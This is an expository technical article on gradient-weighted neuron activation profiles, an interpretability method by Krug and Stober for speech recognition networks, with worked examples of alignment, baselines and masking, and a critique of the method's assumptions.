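# Weighting group-averaged activations by gradient relevance

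## What a weighted activation profile shows

A weighted activation profile summarises how one layer of a neural network responds to a set of related inputs, such as all the stretches of speech that a recogniser transcribes as the letter "a". It takes the average response of each part of the layer to those inputs, relative to that part's response to inputs in general, and multiplies it by an estimate of how strongly the network's output depends on that part. Valerie Krug, Sebastian Stober and colleagues developed the technique between 2017 and 2024, first at Potsdam and then at Magdeburg, as part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They developed it for networks that turn speech into text.

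Much of the technique's design follows from its use on speech. Most interpretability methods draw their results on top of the input. A heat map over a photograph shows at a glance whether a classifier relied on the dog or on the grass behind it, but a heat map over a picture of sound frequencies means little to anyone but a specialist. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compares groups of inputs with one another. Anyone who can hear that a spoken "a" and "e" are closer to each other than to a "t" can check whether the network's internal activity shows the same pattern. But internal activity can follow a sensible pattern and still have little to do with the output, so the technique weights the averages by gradient relevance.

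### Units, activations and gradients

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a fixed function to produce its activation. In the hidden layers of the speech models described below, this function replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input.

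Convolutional networks apply each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions of the input. Each filter produces a series of activations, called a feature map or channel. "Unit" means either a single neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer.

The last layer has one unit for each possible answer. Each unit's raw score is called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

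A gradient is the rate at which a chosen logit changes when one activation changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "s" by 0.05, the gradient is 5. A single backward pass computes the gradients for a whole layer. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with the weights, which are then updated, but here the network stays unchanged.

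A group is any set of inputs that share a property, such as the letter the network predicts for them or the speech sound a human annotator marked in them. Many units are active on nearly every input, so a plain group average mostly shows what all groups have in common. Subtracting a baseline, usually the average over the whole data set, removes that common part. The result is the group's activation profile, called a Neuron Activation Profile (NAP) in the original papers.

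The weights come from relevance, a general term for any estimate of how much a unit matters to the output. The gradient is one such estimate, and the original papers call gradient-based relevance "saliency". Averaging the relevance values over the group and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives a mask. Multiplying the activation profile by this mask gives the weighted profile.

### What a network sees and what it uses

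A unit can stand out in an activation profile even if it has almost no effect on the network's output. For example, a unit in a middle layer of a speech recogniser might be active on hissing sounds and almost nowhere else, so it would stand out in the profile for inputs the recogniser labels "s". But the later layers may give it weights close to zero, or its effects along two later paths may cancel. In either case, switching the unit off would not change the transcript.

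A unit can also be absent from the profile and still matter to the score. For example, a unit that responds to the presence of a voice would be equally active for every letter. Subtracting the baseline removes it from the profile for "s", yet the score for "s" might drop sharply without it.

People often say that a network "sees" a property when its activations differ between inputs with and without it, and that it "uses" the property when its output depends on those activations. Recording activations is enough to show that a network "sees" a property. Saying that it "uses" the property is a causal claim about what the output would have been with different activations. The direct evidence for that claim comes from ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average and rerunning the rest of the network. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, which also draws on neuroscience,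 characterises networks by both their activation patterns and ablations.

A gradient gives the effect of an intervention, but only a very small one on one activation at a time. Where a later part of the calculation has levelled off, a small change does nothing and the gradient is near zero, even if removing the unit would change the output a good deal. Gradients can also overstate a unit's contribution. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, point out that a prediction can be highly sensitive to changes in inactive units. A unit whose activation is zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so a large gradient there describes what would happen if the unit became active, not what it contributed to the prediction. Krug accepts that no definitive method exists for computing relevance.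 A mask made from gradients is therefore an estimate of which units the model uses, and only ablations or similar experiments can confirm it.

The mask also corrects only one of the two failures above. It scales down the hissing unit, which the output does not depend on, but it cannot raise the value of the unit that responds to any voice, because that value is already close to zero and multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 keeps it there. A high value in a weighted profile therefore marks a unit that distinguishes the group and, by the gradient's estimate, matters for the prediction. The network may well need other units to output "s", and finding them requires inspecting the mask by itself or running ablations.

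### From brain recordings to networks

The averaging comes from brain research using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings are noisy, partly because the skull separates the electrodes from the brain and partly because the brain is always doing many things at once. To isolate the response to one event, such as a tone, researchers play the tone many times, line the recordings up at the moment it starts and average them. Activity unrelated to the tone varies from trial to trial and averages out, leaving the consistent response, called the event-related potential.

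A trained network has none of the trial-to-trial noise found in EEG recordings, since the same input always produces the same activations. Averaging instead removes the differences between inputs in the same group, such as the voices and articulations of different speakers producing the same sound. The analogy with EEG is loose because an EEG average estimates one underlying response that researchers assume is present in every trial, whereas an average over many speakers mixes different responses and may not closely match any of them.

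Aligning the inputs is also harder than in an EEG experiment, where the researcher knows when the tone sounded. A recording of a sentence usually has no markers for when each letter occurs. If the inputs are poorly aligned, averaging blurs out their shared features along with everything else. Much of the work on the method has dealt with this problem.

- **2017.** Krug and Stober first adapted the event-related potential to networks by averaging activations for particular spoken words. They assumed that the time at which the network put out its prediction would serve as the alignment point, but that time turned out to be offset from the sound by irregular amounts.
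- **2018, NAvAI.** Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, introduced normalized averaging of aligned inputs, which centres each input on the moment most relevant to the prediction before averaging. It covered only the input, not the hidden layers.
- **2018, NAP.** Krug, Knaebel and Stober (2018), in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, extended the averaging to hidden layers. They gave up alignment and sorted the averaged values within each feature map by size, which made groups comparable at the price of all information about timing.
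- **2020, GradNAP.** Krug and Stober brought alignment back, now in every layer, and added the gradient mask.
- **2021, SNAP.** *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition (2021)* kept the mask under the name of saliency, smoothed out isolated gradient spikes before aligning, and checked the alignment against human annotations of speech sounds.
- **2024.** Krug's dissertation turned the procedure into a set of modules, some of them optional, and applied it to image classifiers as well.

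In the 2018 paper a NAP has no mask, but in the dissertation "NAP" covers the whole family, and masking is one of its options. GradNAP and SNAP always refer to weighted profiles.

### The speech models and their recordings

The networks receive sound as a spectrogram, a grid of time and frequency in which each cell holds the strength of one frequency band at one moment. The 2021 study used a 32-millisecond window, moved along the recording in 8-millisecond steps, and 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which divides low frequencies more finely than high ones because most of what matters in speech is at low frequencies.

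All the models derive from Wav2Letter, a design that Collobert and colleagues published in 2016. Their filters move only along time, whereas an image network's filters usually move in two directions. The first-layer filters cover all 128 bands at once, so each feature map is a single line of values over time. Each layer has hundreds of these maps in no meaningful order, which makes a plot of them hard to read, according to *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*. This is one reason the later analysis compares profiles numerically rather than visually.

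The receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence one output. In the twelve-layer letter model of 2021, it spans 206 time steps. A filter in the first layer covers 48 steps. That layer also halves the time resolution, so each extra position that a later filter covers reaches two steps further in the input. The next eight layers, with filters seven positions wide, add 12 steps each, and a layer with filters 32 positions wide adds another 62. The paper gives the total as 2 seconds, although at 8 milliseconds a step it comes to about 1.65. For the profiles, the researchers cut the recordings into frames exactly as long as the receptive field and took the prediction at the centre of each frame, which draws on the entire frame. They obtained about 330,000 frames, each with a single prediction whose logit has a gradient.

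Training rewards the right sequence of letters or sounds and does not require a target for each time step. Because it does not tie a prediction to the exact moment of the corresponding sound, it is not surprising that the 2017 alignment failed.

The studies of 2018 and 2020 used letter-predicting networks that the researchers had trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of transcribed audiobook recordings. Letters are a poor guide to sound in English. For example, "ough" stands for different sounds in "though", "tough" and "through". Phonemes, the symbols of a phonetic alphabet, describe sounds directly, but LibriSpeech does not annotate them, so Krug and Stober had to obtain them from a second network that converts spelling into pronunciation. This let them form groups by phoneme, but they could not check a prediction against what a speaker had said at a given moment.

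For that reason the 2021 study moved to TIMIT, a much smaller collection in which 630 speakers recorded ten sentences each and annotators marked the start and end of every phoneme. All 630 speakers read the same two sentences, and the researchers left most of those recordings out of training so that the models would not overfit to them. They then trained five models:

- a letter model with twelve layers, which serves as the reference;
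- a phoneme model of the same depth;
- a phoneme model with only six layers;
- a letter model built on the first five layers of the shallow phoneme model, with those layers frozen while the new ones learned;
- the same combined model after further training of all its layers together.

The phoneme models make it possible to measure whether alignment finds the right sound. The combined models provide an expected answer, which is rarer in interpretability work. Their lower layers learned to predict phonemes, so phonemes should form the clearest groups at the fifth layer, and a valid method should find them there.

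The reference model shows signs of heavy memorisation, a drawback of the small data set. Krug counts how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each transcript, and the model's average is 0.23 on training recordings and 8.87 on test recordings. The 2021 paper's defence is that it aims to demonstrate the method, not to build a good recogniser, which seems fair as far as the method goes. But the profiles use both training and test recordings, so they partly describe how the network handles sentences it has already memorised.

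## Choosing groups and layers, and aligning the inputs

An average describes a group well only if the group's members share a feature and that feature appears at the same position in each of them. The analyst therefore has to choose the groups and layers and align the inputs before averaging.

### Groups

The usual starting point is to sort every input into exactly one group by its class. Grouping by predicted class shows the network's activity when it gives a particular answer, right or wrong. Grouping by annotated class shows its activity when a particular thing is present in the input, even if the network has no output for that thing. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* does both with the letter model, grouping frames by the predicted letter and, separately, by the phoneme that annotators had marked at the centre of the frame. This is presumably the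 centre after alignment, because before alignment the sound there seldom has anything to do with the prediction.

Krug also suggests splitting each predicted class into correct and wrong predictions, which would show how the activity behind a wrong prediction of "7" differs from the activity behind a correct one. A finer split has one group for every pair of predicted and annotated classes. With ten digits that makes 100 groups, most of them nearly empty. One of Krug's digit classifiers classifies 98.2% of 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves about 180 mistakes for 90 error groups, an average of two images each.

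The labels can come from outside the network's task. Krug grouped photographs of faces by age, gender and race to see whether an object classifier that had never learned these labels responded differently to the groups. Groups can also overlap, for example when an analyst compares all dog pictures with the pictures of each breed. Profiles of overlapping groups resemble each other partly because they average some of the same inputs. Krug regards this similarity as correct information, since the shared inputs belong to both groups. But this similarity would appear even in an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the network has learned how the groups are related.

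The groups also do not have to cover the whole data set. Keeping only a few similar groups does not change their averages. But if the baseline comes from those same groups, it moves closer to them, and the differences among them stand out more.

Mixed groups are a bigger problem. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequency bands that the vocal tract amplifies. In the profiles, the vowel of "father" (written "aa" in TIMIT) has formants near 700 and 1,200 Hz, and the vowel of "cat" ("ae") near 700 and 1,900 Hz. English spells both with an "a", but the profile of the letter "a" looks like the vowel of "cat". Krug and Stober saw this in their 2020 model and again in the 2021 model, which was trained on different recordings. The most common pronunciation dominates the average and hides the others. The effect is strongest when one part of a group is more uniform than the rest, because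 averaging blurs varied inputs more than similar ones. The 2021 analysis therefore used single phonemes rather than broader categories such as vowels or fricatives.

If a class is too broad and has no finer labels, a clustering algorithm can split it, but Krug warns that good splits are hard to obtain. Inputs with similar pixels do not necessarily have similar content. Activations are a better guide to content, but only if the network has learned sensible concepts, which is what is being investigated. Choosing a layer is also difficult because early layers represent only simple patterns, while late layers may separate only the existing classes.

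### Layers

Krug recommends computing a profile for a whole layer at a time. Layers differ in the number and range of their values, so a profile spanning several would mix incompatible scales.

Software libraries differ in what they count as a layer, and some list the weighted sum and the activation function separately. Krug uses the values after the activation function, because that function gives a deep network most of its expressive power. Krug leaves out layers that only rescale their input, because they add no information. The main example is batch normalisation, which in a trained network multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. A batch-normalisation layer precedes every convolution in the speech models, so this rule removes twelve layers from the reference model. The skipped layers would still not give exactly the same comparisons, because rescaling gives some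 channels more weight than others, which changes the distances between profiles.

In architectures built from repeated multi-layer blocks, Krug looks only at the output of each block. The exception is a large block, such as an entire pretrained network inside a new one, whose inner layers are worth examining separately.

The input can also serve as a layer, with its values in place of activations. For the output layer, the researchers used probabilities in 2018. A confident network gives one letter a probability near 1 and all others a probability near 0, so almost every pair of letters came out equally far apart. The researchers therefore switched to logits.

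### Alignment step by step

The sound behind a prediction can lie well away from the centre of its 206-step frame. Alignment uses gradients to estimate where it is, separately for each input and each layer:

1. Run the network forward, record the layer's activations and find the output unit with the highest logit at the centre of the frame.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to every activation in the layer.
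3. Find the position where relevance peaks.
4. Shift the activations until the peak lies at the centre, cropping the values that run over one edge and filling the gap at the other edge with zeros.
5. Shift the gradients by the same amount, so that the mask computed from them later will match the activations.

For example, a hidden layer of the letter model has 103 positions per frame, 16 milliseconds apart, with the middle at position 52. If relevance peaks at position 70, the procedure drops the first 18 values of every feature map and adds 18 zeros at the end. For images, it shifts the activations horizontally and vertically. It never shifts them across channels, because that would mix different units in the average.

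Each layer has its own peak, so the same recording may shift by different amounts in different layers, and the centres of two layers' profiles may correspond to different moments. The zeros used for padding can also create false patterns at the edges. For example, the unmasked input profile for "a" has high values one second before the centre that come only from padding.

Step 1 requires a prediction, and a network trained without labels does not make one. For an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the researchers suggest using relevance to the compressed layer instead, but they have not tried this.

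### Three rules for finding the peak

The researchers have changed the definition of the peak several times. According to the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2019), the 2018 work tried the most negative gradient, the most positive gradient and the highest value from layer-wise relevance propagation, another relevance measure. Each later publication gives a single rule for hidden layers.

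| Rule | The peak is the position with the highest... | Effect of one isolated gradient spike | Effect of a large gradient on an inactive unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | absolute gradient times activation, for any single unit | Can decide the peak | None |
| 2021 | the same product, after averaging gradients over 2 by 2 blocks | Much weaker | None |
| 2024 | absolute gradient, averaged over all channels | Weak if there are many channels | Counts like any other gradient |

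In 2020, Krug and Stober multiplied |gradient| by activation to keep inactive units from determining the peak. For the input, they used |gradient| alone because they had rescaled their spectrograms to an average of zero. A zero therefore meant average loudness rather than silence, and multiplying by it would have discarded real sound.

The 2021 rule averages each gradient value with its neighbours in a 2 by 2 block. Gradients sometimes have a single very high value surrounded by low ones, and this spike can put the peak in the wrong place. Averaging shrinks such spikes and barely changes smooth regions. On a spectrogram, the neighbours are adjacent in time and frequency. In a hidden layer, however, one dimension of the block spans feature maps, which have no meaningful order, so the averaging mixes gradients of unrelated units.

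In the 2024 version, Krug averages the absolute gradients over all channels and takes the position with the highest average, with optional smoothing. The result can differ a good deal from that of the 2020 rule. Suppose a layer has 256 channels. At one moment, a single channel has a gradient of 6 and an activation of 1, and every other gradient is zero. At another moment, 100 channels have gradients of 1 and activations of 2, and every other gradient is zero. The 2020 rule scores these moments 6 and 2 and picks the first, while the 2024 rule scores them about 0.02 and 0.39 and picks the second.

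The second choice seems more sensible if many units jointly represent a sound. But the 2024 rule no longer includes the activation, so the peak can again fall on inactive units. None of the three publications compares the rules on the same data. Krug's dissertation repeats the 2021 speech results exactly, so those figures presumably come from the 2021 rule and provide little evidence about the newer one.

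### A test with displaced digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each centred in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Krug placed every digit at a random position in an empty image of 56 by 56 pixels, trained a small convolutional network on these images and averaged them by class. Without alignment, the averages showed nothing recognisable.

Aligning the inputs made most digits visible again. The plain averages already showed the ring of "0" and the stroke of "1". The "3" and "4" were only dark blobs until Krug subtracted the baseline, which brought out the gaps between their strokes. The "2" came out off-centre because its peak usually lay at the bottom right, where its horizontal stroke ends. This does no harm, because the digit's position only has to be consistent across the averaged inputs, not central.

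Two digits, "7" and "9", caused problems. Some images of "7" had their peak at the lower end of the diagonal stroke and others near the corner where the two strokes meet, so the average showed two overlapping sevens. The average "9" was unrecognisable. This may be because people write "9" in many ways and the network uses different features for different versions, but Krug thinks it more likely that the network recognises only "0" to "8" and classifies everything else as "9". If so, no part of a "9" would reliably produce the peak, and the unrecognisable average would correctly reflect how the network works. Krug does not test this idea, and the network's 94.8% accuracy on test images of "9", about the same as for "2" and "7", does not settle it. A direct check would be to show the network blank images or scribbles and count how often it answers "9".

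### Tests on speech

In the letter model, the average spectrograms for "a" and "t" looked almost the same before alignment. Afterwards, the "a" had formants and the "t" had the expected abrupt change across all frequencies. The researchers also used TIMIT's annotations to test the alignment numerically, though only for the two models that predict phonemes. For each frame, they checked whether the phoneme annotated at the peak was the one the network had predicted. They also counted how often the predicted phoneme occurred within two time steps (16 milliseconds) of the peak, because an error that small only blurs the average slightly.

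| | Shallow phoneme model | Deep phoneme model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| At the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Within 16 ms of the centre after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average distance from the phoneme | 26 ms | 37 ms |
| Phonemes that mostly align exactly | 44 | 25 of 60 |
| Corrections needed per training recording | 0.59 | 0.15 |
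| Corrections needed per test recording | 15.13 | 15.80 |

No method could score above 93.6%, because the predicted phoneme does not occur in the other 6.4% of frames. With the 16-millisecond allowance, the shallow model comes fairly close to that limit. The test is slightly lenient, because a frame that contains the same phoneme twice counts as correct even if the peak falls on the wrong one.

The deep model's result is much weaker. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* argues that averaging needs only a majority of frames to be in the right place, but the deep model reaches a majority only with the 16-millisecond allowance. The paper attributes this to overfitting. A network that has memorised its training recordings can identify a phoneme without relying on the sound itself, so its gradients peak elsewhere. On this view, the weak result is due to the model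 rather than the alignment method.

The evidence for this is thin. Both models overfit badly, as the corrections per recording show. The deep model makes only about 4% more errors on test recordings than the shallow one, yet its exact alignment is 20 percentage points worse. Its lower error on training recordings fits the idea that it memorises more, but its larger receptive field could also explain the gap. The deep model's receptive field is 206 steps, and the same arithmetic gives 96 for the shallow one. Outside those 96 steps the shallow model's gradients on the input are exactly zero, so its peak cannot be more than about 0.4 seconds from the centre. The deep model's peak can be twice as far away. The larger receptive field may also let the deep model make legitimate use of neighbouring sounds, which carry information about a phoneme. The gradient would then correctly show where the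 network is most sensitive, but it would locate the sound poorly.

The overfitting explanation also makes the method hard to fault, because no result could count against the method if good alignment is treated as its success and poor alignment as a defect of the network. If memorisation causes the poor alignment, alignment should be worse on training recordings than on test recordings. The researchers report only pooled figures, so readers cannot check this.

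The errors for individual phonemes are inconclusive. In the deep model, six of the seven worst-aligned phonemes are closures, the brief silences before the burst of a "p" or a "k". The researchers expected to find that the network recognised a closure from the burst after it, but the sounds at the misplaced peaks showed no such pattern. The 2021 rule could partly explain this, because it multiplies the gradient by intensity and a closure has very little intensity. However, four of the six closures mostly align exactly in the shallow model, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

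The deep model's starting figure of 3.6% also understates how consistently its frames were positioned, so the rise to 38.8% overstates what alignment added. Before alignment, the model's average spectrograms for "aa" and "t" already looked like those sounds and were only off-centre, and Krug concludes that the model makes its predictions with a regular offset. Frames that are all off-centre by the same amount are still usable for averaging, but they score close to zero on this test. A fairer comparison would shift every frame by one fixed amount and measure how many then match. Neither publication reports this, so a fixed shift might do as well as the gradients for this model.

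The uncertainty also affects the letter models, because they have twelve layers, like the deep model, and supply most of the published speech profiles. The researchers could not score these models, since a letter has no single correct sound, but they checked which phonemes lay at the peak. Frames predicted as "b" very rarely had a "b" sound or its closure at the centre before alignment, and most did afterwards. Alignment therefore helps these models, though its accuracy is unknown.

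Krug recommends using data that are already aligned, or aligning them with annotations, and relying on gradients only where neither is possible. This seems right given the deep model's results. Gradient alignment is also safer with networks that perform well on new data.

### How many examples a group needs

Computing activations and gradients for every input takes a lot of computation, so Krug tested how well random subsets reproduce the full profile. The MNIST classes have about 6,000 training images each, and the subsets ranged from a single image to 56.2% of a class. For "0", judged by eye, centred digits needed about 1% of the class, or some 60 images. Displaced digits needed about 10% after alignment, although 1.8% already came close, and 56.2% without alignment. Krug then measured the error over 100 random subsets of each size, and the three conditions ranked in the same order. The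 "2" needed more images than the "0" because people write it in more varied ways.

More variation within a group therefore requires more examples. One summary sentence in the dissertation states that higher variation requires fewer, but this must be a mistake, since it contradicts the results it summarises.

Group sizes on TIMIT range from 99 frames for the rare sound "eng" to 23,556 for "s". Krug computed aligned and masked profiles for the shallow phoneme model and found that groups of all sizes needed a similar number of frames, with a few exceptions such as "oy", which needed fewer. The dissertation therefore recommends using a fixed number of frames per group rather than a fixed percentage.

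Sampling theory predicts this, since the typical error of an average over n random inputs is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation within the group. The size of the group hardly affects the error unless the sample includes most of the group. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, whether the group has 5,000 members or 50,000.

The formula also explains why Krug saw no effect of variation on TIMIT. The number of examples needed grows with the variance, σ². The variance ranged only from 10.8 to 12.9 among the phonemes tested, so the most varied group should need about 20% more frames than the least varied. A difference that small would not show up in sample sizes that rise exponentially from 1 to 12,302.

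These results concern how well a subset reproduces the full average, and the frames in that average are not independent. The roughly 330,000 frames come from about 5,000 recordings, so each recording contributes about 65 heavily overlapping frames on average. A few hundred frames of a rare phoneme may come from far fewer utterances, so the number of separate recordings and speakers in a group matters as well as the number of frames.

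## Computing the profile and its mask

After grouping and alignment, the rest of the method is a short calculation on each layer's activations and gradients. Krug's dissertation is the only publication with a formula for every step. The formulas below are Krug's, in simpler notation.

### The activation profile

Let h(x) be the activation of a unit for input x, and let |G| be the number of inputs in group G. The group average is

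H(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ h(x), summed over all inputs x in G

and the activation profile is this average minus a baseline b:

P(G) = H(G) − b

Each unit has its own average and baseline. In a convolutional layer, each position of each channel has its own too, so every channel in a hidden layer of the letter model adds 103 numbers to the profile.

A layer with four units is enough to follow the whole calculation. Suppose the units feed directly into the logit for the letter "a":

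z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − h₄

Group A holds the inputs for which the network predicts "a", and group B holds those for which it predicts "b". The average activations are (3, 4, 2, 0) in group A and (1, 0, 2, 2) in group B. The baseline is the average of these two, (2, 2, 2, 1), and subtracting it from group A's average gives the profile (+1, +2, 0, −1). The most prominent unit is h₂, although z does not depend on it.

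### Choosing the baseline

Krug describes two ways to compute b. One is to average over all n inputs in the data set:

b = (1/n) × Σ h(x), summed over all inputs

The other is to average over the m group averages, as in the example:

b = (1/m) × Σ H(G), summed over all groups

If the groups divide the data set equally, the results are the same. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose group A has 900 inputs and group B has 100. The average over all inputs is then (2.8, 3.6, 2, 0.2), which is close to group A's own average. Group A's profile shrinks to (+0.2, +0.4, 0, −0.2), while group B's becomes (−1.8, −3.6, 0, +1.8). The network responds as before, but group A now seems to have hardly any characteristic response. Krug makes the average of group averages the default mainly because it ignores group size and so avoids this problem.

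Krug's other reason is the computation needed to average over a whole data set. This reason applies only if the analyst works with samples or leaves some inputs out. If the groups cover the data set without overlapping, the analyst can get the average over all inputs by weighting each group average by group size, with no further passes through the network.

The default gives small groups more influence, as Krug acknowledges. In TIMIT, the phoneme "s" makes up about 7% of the frames and "eng" about 0.03%, but in an average over 61 phoneme groups each counts for 1.6%. The "eng" average has a large sampling error because the group is small, and one sixty-first of that error enters every other profile. No single phoneme dominates TIMIT, so the default has less imbalance to correct there than in the example.

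Unlike an average over all inputs, the default baseline also depends on how the analyst divides the data. If group B is split into two similar halves, two of the three groups have group B's averages. The baseline moves to about (1.67, 1.33, 2, 1.33), and group A's profile grows to (+1.33, +2.67, 0, −1.33).

Krug and Stober subtract the average over all inputs, as does *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*. The dissertation does the same for its speech profiles, although its default is different.

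### What subtraction changes

To show the effect of the baseline, Krug altered activations in a small network trained on MNIST digits so that 20 hidden units were highly active for every digit. In the plain averages, these units looked much the same for all ten classes. Subtracting the baseline showed that they were less active for "4" and "9" and more active for "3" and "5".

Subtracting the baseline also considerably changes the cosine distance between two groups' profiles, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The hidden units in these networks never output negative numbers, so plain averages all point in similar directions. In Krug's example with three groups and two units, the cosine distances ranged from 0.004 to 0.121 before subtraction and from 1.29 to 1.69 after it. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two profiles, stays the same because the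 subtraction shifts all profiles equally.

Krug adds that cosine distance after subtraction equals correlation distance (one minus Pearson's correlation coefficient). That is true only if each profile also averages zero across its units, which subtracting a baseline does not ensure. Group A's profile, for example, adds up to 2. In Krug's two-unit example, correlation distances could only be 0 or 2, because any two points lie on a straight line.

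### The mask

For each input x, let z(x) be the highest logit, whichever output unit it belongs to. The gradient for one unit is

g(x) = ∂z(x) / ∂h(x)

The method averages its absolute value over the group:

R(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ |g(x)|, summed over all inputs x in G

It then rescales these averages. If Rmin and Rmax are the smallest and largest values of R(G) anywhere in the layer, the mask is

M(G) = (R(G) − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

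and the weighted profile is

W(G) = P(G) × M(G)

The absolute value is there because a unit that lowers the logit matters as much as one that raises it. (One sentence in the dissertation has the meanings of positive and negative gradients the wrong way round.)

In the example, the gradients are the coefficients of z, so they are (2, 0, 1, −1) for every input in group A. The table shows the full calculation.

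| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation in group A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average activation in group B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation profile of group A | +1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average absolute gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted profile of group A | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

h₂, the most prominent unit before masking, has dropped to zero, as intended. But h₃ is also at zero, even though it contributes 2 of z's 8 points at group A's average activations. Like a unit that responds to any voice, h₃ is equally active in both groups, so the baseline removed it. An analyst who saw only the weighted profile could not tell h₂ from h₃.

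Subtracting the baseline after multiplying by the mask, instead of before, would give (+1, −2, −1, −1), which makes the irrelevant h₂ the largest in magnitude again. Krug also allows omitting the baseline. Multiplying the plain averages by the mask then gives (3, 0, 1, 0), which shows which units are both active in group A and influential, so h₃ reappears and the silent h₄ drops out.

### Which logit the gradient belongs to

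The gradient is always computed for the network's own prediction, even if the groups come from human annotations. A group of frames annotated as "k" may include frames for which the letter model predicts "c", "k" or "q". The group's mask then averages the gradients of three different logits, and wrong predictions count as much as correct ones.

The logit is also an imperfect proxy for the answer. A unit that raises every logit by the same amount has a large gradient, but removing it would not change the probabilities.

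Groups with different predictions also get different masks. Suppose the logit for "b" is h₃ + 2h₄. Group B's gradients are then (0, 0, 1, 2) and its mask is (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Its activation profile, (−1, −2, 0, +1), is the negative of group A's, but its weighted profile is (0, 0, 0, +1). The activation of h₁ is 1 above the baseline in group A and 1 below it in group B, but its weighted value is +1 in group A and 0 in group B. A difference between two weighted profiles can therefore come from the activations, the masks or both.

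The masks also make Euclidean distances depend on the baseline. The analyst multiplies the baseline by a different mask for each group, so it no longer cancels out. Without masks, groups A and B are 4.90 apart with any baseline. With masks, the distance is 1.80 if the baseline is the average of the group averages, and 1.91 if it is the average over all inputs in the unbalanced data set with 900 and 100 inputs. The speech studies cluster weighted profiles by Euclidean distance, so their clusters depend partly on the choice of baseline.

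### Reading the sign

*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) explains that the sign of a weighted value comes entirely from subtracting the baseline. The sign shows whether the unit is more or less active than the baseline, not whether the unit raises or lowers the logit.

In the example, h₄ helps "a" even though its weighted value is −0.5, because an active h₄ would lower z and h₄ is inactive in group A. Multiplying the activation profile by the signed gradients gives (+2, 0, 0, +1). These values add up to 3, the difference between z at group A's average activations (8) and z at the baseline (5), and h₄ contributes 1 of the 3. Similarly, a unit that is unusually active and lowers the logit would have a positive weighted value.

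Signs become harder to read when the analyst reduces a channel to a single number. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* averages the channel's weighted values over time. Krug and Stober instead add up the absolute values and attach the sign of the plain sum:

r = sign(Σ W) × Σ |W|, summed over the positions of the channel

A channel with the values +3 and −3.1 has an average of −0.05, which makes it look inactive, but its r is −6.1. The size of r shows that the channel responds strongly at some moments. A small change in the values can flip its sign, however, since r would be +5.9 if the second value were −2.9. Krug and Stober use r to pick the five most responsive channels, then construct an input that excites those with a positive r and suppresses those with a negative one. A tiny change in the profile could therefore move a channel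 from one group to the other.

### Averaging before multiplying

The gradients in the example are the same for every input because z is a plain weighted sum. In a deep network they vary, because a hidden unit with an output of zero blocks any gradient that would pass through it, and which units output zero depends on the input. The method averages activations and gradients separately, so the averages don't preserve which gradient went with which activation.

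Suppose z = g × h, where the rest of the network determines g. The gradient of z with respect to h is then g. A group has two inputs, with activations 4 and 0.

| | Gradients 0 and 2 | Gradients 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2 | 2 |
| Average gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the averages | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution for each input | 0 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Average contribution | 0 | 4 |

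If the gradients are 0 and 2, the unit contributes nothing, because the later layers don't use it when it is active. If they are 2 and 0, it contributes 4 on average. The product of the average activation and the average gradient is 2 in both cases.

The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With a baseline and absolute gradients, the relation is

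average of |g| × (h − b) = average of |g| × (average of h − b) + covariance of |g| and h

The method computes the product on the right and leaves out the covariance. In the table, the covariance is −2 in one case and +2 in the other, as large in magnitude as the product.

Similarly, a unit in a speech model might respond to "s" only in high voices, while later layers depend on it only when the voice is low. Its average activation and average gradient for "s" would both be high, so it would stand out in the weighted profile even though it never contributed to a prediction.

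The covariance is zero if the gradient is constant within the group. Its size in other cases is unknown, and none of the three publications includes it in the calculation. Adding it would take little extra computation, because the program already uses each input's activations and gradients and would only have to keep one more running sum, of their products. The alignment rules of 2020 and 2021 already compute |g| × h for every input to find the peak. Averaging |g| × (h − b) directly would account for the covariance, but the result would no longer separate neatly into a profile and a mask.

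### What rescaling removes

Rescaling turns the smallest average absolute gradient in the layer into 0, however large it is. If a layer has three units with average absolute gradients of 5, 6 and 7, their mask values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first unit disappears from the weighted profile, although the logit is about 70% as sensitive to it as to the third. Dividing by the maximum instead would give 0.71, 0.86 and 1.

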